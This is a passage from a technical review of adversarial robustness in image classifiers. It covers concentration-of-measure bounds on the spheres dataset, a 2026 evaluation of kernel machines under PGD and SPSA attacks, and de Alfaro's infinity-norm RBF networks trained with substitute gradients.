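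Even so, a typical inner point is close to an error. Half of its squared length lies in the directions with coefficient 1.2, so its sum is 0.8. For the sum to reach 1, three quarters must lie in those directions, which takes a turn of only 15 degrees, a distance of about 0.26. By comparison, two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues measured these distances in most detail for a ReLU network with two hidden layers, which was trained on 50 million fresh points and also made no errors on 20 million test points. They searched for errors with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after each step, so that it stays on its sphere and keeps its true class. The nearest errors they found were at a mean distance of 0.18. When the attack could also leave the sphere, it found points between the spheres, at a mean distance of 0.08, that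 the network assigned to the outer class. This is about half the distance to the ideal boundary, 0.15. In two dimensions, the same architecture made no visible errors after training on only 100 points, and the highest dimension in which the attack found no errors was about 60.

They also started the quadratic network from an error-free solution, with all its coefficients in the permitted range. It gave points on the inner sphere a 0.0016 probability of belonging to the outer sphere, and points on the outer sphere a probability of 0.9994. If the coefficients were equal, these probabilities would correspond to a value of about 0.76 for each, which puts the decision boundary almost exactly halfway between the spheres. The cross-entropy loss was still slightly above zero, so training continued to change the weights. The average loss on test points fell, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and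 after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples.

Each coordinate's small contribution to the sum helps explain this. In 500 dimensions, a typical inner point has a squared coordinate of about 1/500 along any given axis, so raising one coefficient from 0.76 to 1.2 changes the sum for that point by less than 0.001. But it creates errors near that axis. Training can therefore slightly improve results on the sampled points while creating a large error where hardly any points fall.

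### The link between error rate and distance

Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors cannot be both common and far away from most points, whatever the model. Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, let $p$ be its accuracy there, at least 0.5 but below 1, and let $D(E)$ be the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest point in $E$. Then

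$$D(E)=O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

which means that the distance is at most a constant times the expression in brackets.

The proof starts from an isoperimetric inequality, which limits how slowly a set of a given size can grow when one adds every point within a certain distance of it. On a sphere, the error set of a given size with the greatest average distance from the other points is a cap, the part that a flat cut slices off around a pole, so the proof only needs to calculate the distance for caps. In high dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. This is called concentration of measure. A cap that contains a share $1-p$ of the sphere begins at height $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt d$, which is roughly its distance from the equator and hence from most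 points.

For $d=500$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)=2.33$ and the greatest possible average distance is about $2.33/22.4=0.10$. Doubling this distance would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. At an error rate of $10^{-11}$, the maximum is 0.30.

Gilmer and colleagues tested how close trained networks came to this limit. They used the quadratic network, the two-layer ReLU network and an eight-layer ReLU network with over 29 million parameters, with training sets from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. At various stages of training, the measured distances were close to those of a cap with the same error rate. This comparison covers only error rates large enough to measure on 100,000 samples. The fully trained ReLU network seems to have been less robust than its accuracy allowed. It made no errors on 10 million inner points, so its error rate was probably below $3\times10^{-7}$.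 A cap with an error rate that low would lie at least 0.22 away, but the measured distance was 0.18.

The theorem sets no limit for a classifier without errors. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the argument to other distributions, with a bound containing the factor $\sqrt{\log(1/\text{error})}$, which grows very slowly as accuracy improves and becomes infinite only when the error is zero. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it credits Gilmer and colleagues with showing that even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples on the spheres, and the quadratic network trained on fresh points is a counterexample to that claim.

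### What a stronger optimiser would have changed

The flawed quadratic network had practically no training errors left to correct. At an error rate of $10^{-11}$, a million random points would almost certainly contain no mistakes. The remaining cross-entropy does not help to correct the coefficients either, because multiplying $w$ and $b$ by the same constant greater than 1 moves all the scores further from zero but leaves every $\alpha_i$ unchanged. Once a network classifies every training point correctly, this scaling alone can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, whether all its coefficients are correct or hundreds are wrong. An optimiser that was better only at lowering the training loss would therefore have had no effect on the vulnerability, unless it also happened to favour coefficients of similar size.

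This is clear evidence against the 2014 hope that stronger optimisation would be sufficient to remove adversarial vulnerability. The model is quadratic, it can represent the perfect answer, and a standard optimiser fits the training data. The remaining errors come from an objective that averages over a finite sample. Even when the optimiser started at a perfect, robust solution, it left that solution while reducing the average loss. The network was shallow, however, so the experiment does not show whether the deep quadratic models of 2014 also had an optimisation problem.

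More data did solve the problem. The weights affect the score only through the symmetric matrix $wW^\top W$, which has 125,250 free entries for 500 inputs. A million training points give about eight per entry, and 50 million give about 400. Robust learning can need more examples than accurate learning in other settings too. Another remedy would be to change the objective to a loss on the worst point of each sphere, which would penalise the extreme coefficients directly. For quadratic functions, that point can be computed exactly.

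Another method can also work with less data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) proposes linking all data points closer than a chosen threshold and classifying them by the structure of the resulting graph. Random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are nearly always about $r\sqrt2$ apart, which is 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer. With a threshold just above 1.41, the inner points form one dense cluster and the outer points remain isolated. The paper concludes that this gives a nearly perfect classifier from a modest sample, even under attack. The method suits this dataset unusually well, but it shows that a modest sample can contain enough information for robust classification.

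### Spheres and real images

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that their dataset was unlikely to capture the geometry of natural images, and they tested how far the theorem might carry over to MNIST. A sphere looks the same in every direction, so the average distance to a cap depends only on the cap's size. MNIST images vary much more in some directions than in others. When the researchers cut off 1% of the images with a flat boundary across the direction of greatest variation, the average L2 distance from a test image to the far side of the boundary was 6.59. A boundary across a direction of low variation cut off only 0.01% of the images, yet the average distance was just 0.084.

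An error rate of 1% therefore does not force errors to be close on MNIST. An ordinary convolutional network that they trained had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3, far below 6.59. A published defence had an error rate of 1.4% and an estimated distance of 5.0, although they expected the true distance to be somewhat smaller. They concluded that robustness could be improved without reducing the test error.

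Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) later measured concentration on image datasets more generally in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They searched for a set that contains a given share of the images and has as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget. If a classifier errs only on this set, its robust accuracy is the share of images that are neither in the set nor within the budget of it. Each set they found therefore shows that concentration permits at least that robust accuracy at that clean error rate. In most of their settings, this was far above the robust accuracy of the best models.

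Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, raised the estimated limit further by searching only among sets with a flat boundary. For CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the estimate rose from about 82% to above 93%, about twice the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the main cause of vulnerability on these benchmarks. They did not construct a classifier that reaches the limit, and one might be hard to learn. A real classifier's errors also need not fall in the regions that a search algorithm selects. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore restricts the search to error sets with enough human disagreement about the images' labels. This restriction can only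 lower the limit, and the paper presents the result as a more accurate estimate. A recent theoretical text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), likewise treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

A local version of the argument fits real images better. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) considers noisy copies of a single image instead of the distribution of all images. If a linear model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel, the nearest error is exactly $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from the clean image. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. In tests of neural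 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the nearest errors that PGD could find were at roughly the distances given by this formula for linear models. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

They also applied the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise, which holds for any classifier. For a given error rate on noisy copies of an image, the median distance from a copy to the nearest error is greatest when the error set has a flat boundary. A curved boundary cannot increase this maximum, so a more non-linear network can raise it only by making fewer errors on the noisy copies. However, the inequality applies to distances from the noisy copies, and a curved boundary could still keep errors farther from the clean image.

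## Kernel machines retested with modern attacks in 2026

A Gaussian kernel machine is closely related to the RBF network of 2014, but it has a unit on every training image instead of one template per class. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked such models with modern methods and concluded that they are more robust than ordinary neural networks and sometimes compete with adversarially trained ones. The results on simple images partly support this, but the largest difference they highlight is at a perturbation budget far beyond the one used to train the adversarially trained networks. The advantage also nearly disappears on CIFAR-10, and an older attack on similar models suggests that their attacks may have been too weak.

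### A convex problem for the trainer

The study mainly used two kernels in the weighted sum $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i K(x,x_i)$, where each $\alpha_i$ contains one weight per class:

$$K_{\text{Gauss}}(x,z)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-z\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),\qquad K_{\text{Lap}}(x,z)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-z\rVert}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The length scale $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With $\sigma=2$, both kernels give 0.135 at a distance of 4, but at a distance of 8 the Gaussian kernel gives 0.0003 and the Laplacian 0.018. The Laplacian kernel also has a sharp peak at each training image, while the Gaussian kernel is rounded there. Both belong to the Matérn family, whose smoothness parameter $\nu$ is 1/2 for the Laplacian kernel and infinite for the Gaussian.

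The training images stay fixed, unlike the centres in the deep RBF networks of 2014, so the scores are linear in the weights and training is a convex problem. This holds for all three losses in the study: squared error (kernel ridge regression), hinge loss (the support vector machine, SVM) and cross-entropy (kernel logistic regression). Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights and solves the linear equations $(K+\lambda I)\alpha=Y$, where $K$ holds the pairwise similarities and $Y$ the correct answers. The attacker's problem is not convex, because the input $x$ appears inside the exponentials.

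### Design and main results

Yadav and colleagues used three sets of small greyscale images: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (an extended version of MNIST). They ran smaller tests on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and three tabular datasets. They compared the kernel machines with fully connected networks, the small convolutional network LeNet-5 and the much larger WideResNet-28-10. For each kind of model, they chose the settings with the best clean accuracy on validation data, so they did not select the kernel machines for robustness.

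They ran PGD for 100 steps of size $\varepsilon/10$ and the part of AutoAttack that maximises cross-entropy, then reported the lower of the two accuracies. To check for gradient masking, they also ran SPSA, which estimates gradients from loss values alone.

The following table gives PGD accuracies, in per cent, for models trained without adversarial examples.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, clean | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 |
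|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| LeNet-5 | 90.5 | 26.9 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the kernel machines were far more robust than the networks at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On KMNIST, the undefended WideResNet was more robust than all of them at that budget, and most of the kernel machines overtook the networks only at larger budgets. Kernel machines are therefore not consistently more robust than ordinarily trained networks, even on simple images.

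The study's most striking result is on KMNIST at 40/255, where Gaussian logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, against 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet and 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected network. But Yadav and colleagues had trained those networks at 16/255, so the test budget was two and a half times the training budget. Adversarial training penalises errors only within its own budget. A fair comparison would use a LeNet adversarially trained at 40/255.

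They also searched for the smallest perturbation that changed a model's answer on each of 423 KMNIST test images. For the median image, this perturbation was nearly twice as large for logistic regression as for the adversarially trained networks. This is better evidence of an advantage because it does not depend on a chosen test budget, although training the networks at a larger budget would probably have narrowed the gap.

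The other kernel machines did much worse at 40/255. Gaussian ridge regression and Laplacian logistic regression each kept 12.5% accuracy, and the Gaussian SVM kept 16.2%, though an appendix table gives only 3.9% for a Gaussian SVM at this perturbation size. All of these are below the adversarially trained LeNet, so using a kernel cannot by itself explain the 73.4%.

How logistic regression was fitted may explain part of the difference. Yadav and colleagues tuned its length scale and learning rate, but they list no search over a penalty on its weights. Without a penalty, as in the sphere experiment, larger weights keep lowering the loss once the model classifies every training image correctly, so the result depends on when training stops. If training starts from zero weights and corrects each image's own weights in proportion to its error, then after the first step each training image raises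 the score of its own class by an amount that depends on its similarity to the input. If training stopped near this point, the model would fit the data less closely, and inputs might also be harder to push across its decision boundary.

Gaussian logistic regression also had lower clean accuracy than LeNet and WideResNet. On Fashion-MNIST it reached 87.0%, compared with 90.5% for LeNet and 93.6% for WideResNet. On QMNIST it reached 97.5%, compared with 98.9% for LeNet and 99.5% for WideResNet.

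### Were the attacks strong enough?

SPSA picks a random pattern $\Delta$ of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and measures the loss after a small move of size $a$ along the pattern and after the opposite move:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{L(x+a\Delta)-L(x-a\Delta)}{2a}\,\Delta$$

Yadav and colleagues averaged 16 of these estimates per step, or 32 for logistic regression. Adversarial examples that SPSA finds but PGD misses are a sign of masking.

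They found such a case in Laplacian random-feature classifiers. A random-feature model saves computation by replacing the sum over training images with a weighted sum of random waves, whose average reproduces the kernel. For the Laplacian kernel, the wave frequencies are drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces very large values. On KMNIST at 20/255, a model with 50,000 waves had 81.1% accuracy under PGD but 8.6% under SPSA.

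Rapid waves in a function can give an attack the wrong direction. For example, $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ rises almost steadily, because the wave never shifts it by more than 0.01, but its derivative swings between −9 and 11, so the local slope is often negative. Comparing values 0.1 apart gives a slope between 0.8 and 1.2, which is accurate enough for an attack to follow. Gaussian random-feature models draw fewer extreme frequencies, and PGD remained the stronger attack on them. Their robustness also rose steadily with the number of features.

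For the full kernel machines, SPSA was weaker than PGD wherever it was tested, and Yadav and colleagues take this as evidence that no masking occurred. But SPSA was often very weak, so a stronger attack might still beat PGD. On KMNIST at 40/255, for example, Laplacian ridge regression kept 61.4% accuracy under SPSA and 13.5% under PGD. SPSA also changed each pixel by at most 0.001 when estimating gradients, so in a flat region its estimates would have been as uninformative as PGD's gradients. For Gaussian logistic regression, the paper compares SPSA with PGD on Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST but not on KMNIST, where the 73.4% was measured.

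One reason for concern comes from *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017), which attacked Gaussian SVMs on MNIST by lowering the score of the predicted class. With a length scale of about 3.2, clean accuracy was 87.2% and the attack succeeded on roughly 92% of images. With a length scale of 1, clean accuracy rose to 94.8% and the attack succeeded on only 24%. The narrower kernel seemed both more accurate and much more robust.

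They then changed the attack to lower the ratio $f_1/f_2$ of the top score to the runner-up, instead of just the top score $f_1$. The success rate against the same narrow-kernel SVMs rose to 100%. Like FGSM against the RBF network of 2014, the first attack moved images away from their own class without bringing them closer to another. This is a weakness because, far from all the training images, every score and its gradient approach zero, and the original class can stay slightly ahead.

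Han and Rubinstein argue that lowering the difference $f_1-f_2$ would not solve the problem. If the scores fall from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1, their difference halves, but their ratio is still 4 and the predicted class is the same. Cross-entropy also depends only on differences between scores, so the attacks in the 2026 study could have been drawn into the same regions. Unlike the first attack of 2017, they had some pull towards other classes, and it is unclear how often they would have failed. The ratio attack needs a positive runner-up score, and it succeeded on only 71.2% of images in another set of digits, where this score was negative.

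Cross-entropy has a further weakness for kernel ridge regression, which learns to output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine. Softmax converts those exact scores to a probability of only 0.23 for the correct class and 0.085 for each of the others. The attack therefore starts by pushing towards all nine wrong classes equally, although concentrating on the closest one would work better.

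On Fashion-MNIST, the accuracy of Laplacian logistic regression fell only from 33.8% to 30.6% and then 26.0% as the budget rose from 32/255 to 40/255 and then 55/255, while the SVM with the same kernel fell from 12.7% to 4.5% and then 0.3%. The slow decline also deserves a check, because the remaining images may be hard to attack or the attack may have been stuck on them. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, but they consider this unlikely because the loss surface should be smooth. However, a smooth surface can also be flat, as it was for the narrow-kernel SVMs of 2017. An obvious next test would be to run the rest of AutoAttack, especially its score-ratio and random-search attacks.

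### Length scale, smoothness and earlier findings

Yadav and colleagues varied the settings of kernel ridge regression one at a time. With the Laplacian kernel, shorter length scales generally gave higher accuracy under strong attacks but often lower clean accuracy. With the Gaussian kernel, the effect of length scale was less regular and depended on the dataset. Smoother Matérn kernels were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, but there was no clear pattern on Fashion-MNIST. The ridge penalty had little effect until it was large enough to reduce clean accuracy.

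The effect of the length scale fits the linearity argument of 2014. If $\sigma$ is much larger than the distances between images, the Gaussian kernel is close to $1-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. Expanding the square gives

$$f(x)\approx c+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top}x-\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

where $c$ does not depend on $x$. As long as the weights stay moderate, a very wide kernel thus produces a linear model with one extra term for the overall brightness of the image. A shorter length scale makes the model more non-linear. It also creates more flat regions, however, and the tests of length scale and smoothness used only PGD. Some of the measured improvement could therefore be masking.

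Earlier studies were less favourable to kernel machines. Wang's *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings* (2021) found that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) tested detectors of malicious PDF files and found Gaussian SVMs more secure than linear ones, but attackers could still evade them. *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines* (2022) reported fooling rates of up to 100% for Gaussian and polynomial SVMs.

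Yadav and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Wang to tuning, writing that a Gaussian kernel is robust if its settings are right. The kernel's width, or length scale, can change the outcome. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) varied only the width of a Gaussian SVM's kernel. On 200 clean test points, two widths gave macro-F1 scores (F1 averaged over the classes) of 0.606 and 0.607. Under a strong attack, the narrow kernel scored exactly the same as a model that always gives the same answer. The wide kernel scored 0.173 lower than that, so the attack had driven it to systematically wrong answers.

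These results show that clean accuracy alone cannot identify the more robust width, and that a narrow kernel can fail in a different way, by losing all information about the input. Tuning could therefore plausibly explain some of the disagreement with the earlier studies, but Han and Rubinstein found that a well-tuned kernel can look robust against one attack and fail completely against another.

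Theory supports a more limited claim. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) proved in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* that kernel classifiers approach the best possible robust accuracy on well-separated data as the number of examples grows without limit. Real training sets are finite, and the choice of kernel still matters. Under certain conditions, infinitely wide neural networks behave like kernel machines with a kernel determined by the architecture. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) uses this connection to study adversarial examples. A kernel machine with a similar kernel may therefore behave much like a neural network.

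### Adversarial training with a convex approximation

Adversarial training of a kernel machine is hard because it requires searching for the worst point around each training image. *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (Wu, Hu and Gu) and other earlier methods dealt with perturbations in the kernel's feature space, where the model is linear. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) also perturbs the features, which avoids this search. But an attacker changes pixels, and a region in feature space may include points that don't correspond to any image.

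Yadav and colleagues approximate the attack on the pixels directly. For two classes with scores of either sign, the derivation has three steps:

1. Replace the loss around each image by its tangent. The worst L-infinity perturbation then raises the loss by $\varepsilon\,|\ell_i'(f(x_i))|\,\lVert\nabla f(x_i)\rVert_1$, where $\ell_i'$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the score.
2. The product of the two slopes is not convex in $f$. For the logistic loss, however, $|\ell_i'|$ never exceeds 1, so replace it by 1.
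3. Minimise the result, which is convex because $\nabla f$ depends linearly on $f$:

$$\min_f\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_i(f(x_i))+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla f(x_i)\rVert_1\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert f\rVert^2$$

The added term penalises scores that change steeply at the training images. The solution also needs the kernel's derivatives, with an extra weight for each pixel of each training image, or about 47 million weights for 60,000 images of 784 pixels. With ten classes, Yadav and colleagues reduced this number by restricting the form of the solution, which made the problem non-convex again. Training then took about 24 hours, compared with 12 minutes for an adversarially trained LeNet and 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression.

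The method improved robustness, but on Fashion-MNIST the resulting model had the lowest clean accuracy of those compared. The method also relies on a linear approximation of a strongly non-linear model, which is accurate only for small budgets. At the KMNIST training budget of 16/255, a perturbation can have an L2 length of 1.76, close to the chosen length scale of 2. A Gaussian unit's response has zero slope at its centre, so the linear approximation gives no change, but the true response falls from 1 to 0.68 over that distance. The minimum the method finds need not be the most robust model.

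### Learned features and harder images

An ordinary kernel gives every pixel equal importance. Recursive feature machines adapt their distance measure to the task by using $K(\sqrt M x,\sqrt M z)$, where the matrix $M$ stretches some directions and shrinks others. For example, if $M$ is 4 in some direction, a change of 0.1 there counts as 0.2. Training alternates between fitting the weights and resetting $M$ to the average of $\nabla f(x_i)\nabla f(x_i)^\top$ over the training images. Directions in which the scores change quickly count for more in the next round.

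Feature learning improves accuracy but probably also helps the attacker, who can use the directions it learns. Yadav and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of Laplacian machines fell as the number of feature-learning rounds rose. On SVHN, feature learning raised a Gaussian machine's clean accuracy from 62.6% to 82.5% but lowered its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 34.4% to 21.3%. At budgets up to 2/255, the version with learned features still had higher robust accuracy.

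The CIFAR-10 tests covered only five pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes against frogs, and the kernel machines had little advantage. They beat fully connected networks in four of the five pairs, by up to 4 percentage points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under L2 attacks and more robust under L-infinity attacks. Results on the three tabular datasets were mixed, and the fully connected network was clearly ahead on one of them.

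A stronger optimiser would not have changed the results for kernel ridge regression, because solving its linear equations already gives the exact minimum of the training loss. Its limitation on photographs is more likely the distance it uses to compare images, since two pictures of the same object can differ in nearly every pixel. Recursive feature machines learn a better distance, and on SVHN this made them more accurate but easier to attack, except at the smallest attack budgets.

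## Attempts to train deep networks of distance-based units

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deep networks of distance-based units, which would learn new centres in every layer. Kernel machines avoid this problem by keeping their centres fixed. Later researchers tried to solve it by changing the gradient, the loss or the units. Luca de Alfaro's 2018 networks are the closest test of the 2014 suggestion that better optimisation might make it possible to train more non-linear networks that resist adversarial examples, because they have strongly non-linear units in every layer and became accurate only when he changed the optimisation rule.

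### A unit that measures only the largest difference

de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the linearity argument and looked for a unit in which small changes to many pixels cannot add up. After much experimentation he settled on this variant of the Gaussian RBF unit:

$$N(x)=\exp\Big(-\max_{1\le i\le n}\big(u_i(x_i-w_i)\big)^2\Big)$$

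The vector $w$ is the stored centre, and the scale $u_i\ge0$ sets how much input $i$ matters. The unit uses only the largest scaled difference, which is an infinity-norm distance, whereas an ordinary Gaussian unit sums the squared differences over all inputs. Its output is close to 1 only if every input with a large scale is near its stored value, so it resembles a logical AND. De Alfaro alternated layers of these units with layers of units that compute $1-N(x)$, whose output approaches 1 when at least one input with a large scale is far from its stored value.

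To see how far an attacker can move such a unit, let $r=\max_i u_i|x_i-w_i|$, so that the output is $e^{-r^2}$. Under an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$, each difference $|x_i-w_i|$ changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so $r$ changes by at most $\varepsilon u_{\max}$, where $u_{\max}$ is the largest scale. The slope of $e^{-r^2}$ has size $2re^{-r^2}$, which peaks at $\sqrt{2/e}\approx0.86$ when $r=1/\sqrt2$. Therefore

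$$|N(x+\eta)-N(x)|\le\sqrt{2/e}\;u_{\max}\,\varepsilon$$

The number of inputs does not appear in this bound, whereas a linear unit's largest shift grows in proportion to it if the weights stay the same size. An ordinary Gaussian unit lies in between. Its bound contains $\sqrt{\sum_iu_i^2}$ instead of $u_{\max}$, so it grows with the square root of the number of inputs. With 784 pixels and $\varepsilon=0.3$, a linear unit whose weights average 0.05 in size can shift by 11.8. An infinity-norm unit with a largest scale of 3 can shift by at most 0.77. (De Alfaro's printed formula for a single unit has $2/e$ and $u_{\max}^2$ instead, but the values he reports for whole networks fit the bound above.)

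A bound on one unit does not make a whole network robust. With four layers and scales of up to 3, the bound grows to about $2.57^4\approx44$. Multiplying that by a perturbation budget of 0.3 gives about 13, far more than the output range of 0 to 1. De Alfaro also found that such bounds are a poor way to compare architectures. By penalising large weights, he brought the bound for some ReLU networks down from about 275,000 to a few hundred, yet FGSM still fooled them easily.

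### Training with substitute gradients

These networks are hard to train because the Gaussian is nearly flat far from its centre, as in the deep RBF networks of 2014, and because the maximum passes the gradient to only one input at a time. In a unit with 784 inputs, each training example corrects only one of the 784 stored values.

De Alfaro left the network's function as it was and changed only the derivatives that training uses in the chain rule. Writing $z_i=(u_i(x_i-w_i))^2$ and $z=\max_iz_i$, he made two replacements:

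$$\frac{d}{dz}e^{-z}=-e^{-z}\;\longrightarrow\;-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+z}},\qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial z_i}\in\{0,1\}\;\longrightarrow\;e^{z_i-z}$$

At $z=9$, the true derivative of the exponential has size 0.00012 and the substitute has size 0.32, so a distant centre still receives a usable correction. If three inputs have squared differences of 4, 3.5 and 1, the true derivatives of the maximum are 1, 0 and 0. The substitutes are 1, 0.61 and 0.05, so inputs with squared differences near the maximum also receive some of the correction. The exact shape of the substitutes doesn't seem to matter much, since de Alfaro trained networks successfully with a range of exponents in both formulas.

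He also restricted the scales to between 0.01 and 3 and the stored values to between 0 and 1, the range of both the pixels and the units' outputs. This meant $z$ could never exceed 9, whereas the squared distances in an ordinary RBF network on MNIST can easily reach 50. The true gradients were therefore small, but not as small as in the 2014 networks.

Because the substitute gradient does not always point downhill, a step can raise the true loss, and training can stop at a point that is not a minimum. The method still worked well in practice. De Alfaro trained a network with layers of 512, 512, 512 and 10 units on MNIST, using AdaDelta, a variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes. After 30 passes through the data, accuracy had levelled off at 86.4% with the true gradients and 96.8% with the substitute gradients. A smaller network with layers of 128, 128 and 10 units reached 82.4% with the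 true gradients and 95.0% with the substitutes. A deeper network with 128 units per hidden layer reached 95.5%, while a comparable sigmoid network stayed at 11.2%, barely better than guessing.

Because the architecture was the same in both cases, the substitute-gradient runs prove that better weights existed and that training with true gradients had failed to find them. The 2014 experiments could not show this. Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold (2019) continued the work in *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, renaming the unit "max of weighted distance". When they switched to true gradients after the substitutes had stopped improving the network, training accuracy rose further, but test accuracy barely changed. The true gradient thus seems adequate once the centres are near the data, and the main obstacle is the flat region that training has to cross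 first.

However, the method did not fully solve the problem that Goodfellow and colleagues had faced. De Alfaro tried ordinary RBF units, which use Euclidean distance, and found them harder to train even with substitute gradients, especially in deep networks. This surprised him, because Euclidean distance is the smoother function. The difficulty probably arises partly because Euclidean distance adds up the differences over all inputs, so a typical image is much further from a typical centre and the response is flatter.

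### Attacks that use the trainer's gradients

Units with such flat responses can easily cause gradient masking, and de Alfaro's first tests could not rule this out. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, his network kept 94.9% accuracy under FGSM, 93.3% under a ten-step version of FGSM, and 93.3% under PGD. But his PGD attack was weak. It followed the gradient itself rather than its sign, and it left an ordinary ReLU network at 67.4% accuracy, while ten-step FGSM reduced the same kind of network to 0.06%.

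Agrawal and colleagues then gave the attacker the same substitute gradients that the trainer had used. This adaptive attack was clearly stronger, as the following accuracies on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$ show.

| Network and gradients used by the attacker | Clean | FGSM | Ten sign steps | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.62% | 1.98% | 0.06% | 81.20% |
| Sigmoid | 96.88% | 0.71% | 0.11% | 40.75% |
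| Infinity-norm units, true gradients | 96.96% | 94.90% | 93.27% | 92.30% |
| Infinity-norm units, substitute gradients | 96.96% | 85.88% | 78.92% | 90.70% |

The true gradients had therefore hidden some of the vulnerability, since the ten-step attack found adversarial examples for about another 14% of the images. The remaining 78.9% is still an upper bound, because the ten-step attack started from the original image and the attack with random restarts was again the weak form of PGD. Combining sign steps with many random starts would be an obvious improvement.

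Agrawal and colleagues also calculated a lower bound that does not depend on any attack. They start with each pixel's range within the budget, calculate the smallest and largest output of every unit in the first layer, and pass these ranges to the next layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer.

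Suppose a unit has two inputs, with stored values of 0 and scales of 3 and 1. If the first input can lie between 0 and 0.2 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, the largest scaled difference lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so the output lies between $e^{-0.64}=0.53$ and $e^{-0.16}=0.85$. In a linear unit, the uncertainties of all the inputs add up, and after a few layers the ranges are usually too wide to be useful. Taking a maximum avoids this accumulation, so this simple method can work here.

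With this method, Agrawal and colleagues certified an accuracy above 80% at $\varepsilon=0.2$. If the calculation is right, gradient masking cannot have produced this guarantee. However, the formula in their text takes the maximum over the inputs where the unit's definition requires the minimum. In the example above, it would give a lower limit of 0.70 instead of 0.53. This is probably a misprint, but the guarantee holds only if their program used the correct rule.

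Agrawal and colleagues compared the guarantee with ReLU networks trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. For perturbation budgets between 0.05 and 0.25, the infinity-norm network's certified accuracy was higher than the ReLU networks' accuracy under attack. The comparison probably favours the new units, because they trained each ReLU network once, for ten passes through the data, with either FGSM-type or weak PGD examples.

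### How much this supports the 2014 suggestion

On MNIST, these experiments support the suggestion better than any earlier ones. The model was strongly non-linear in every layer, a different optimisation rule made it accurate, and it had certified robustness without adversarial training. But its clean accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower than the ReLU network's.

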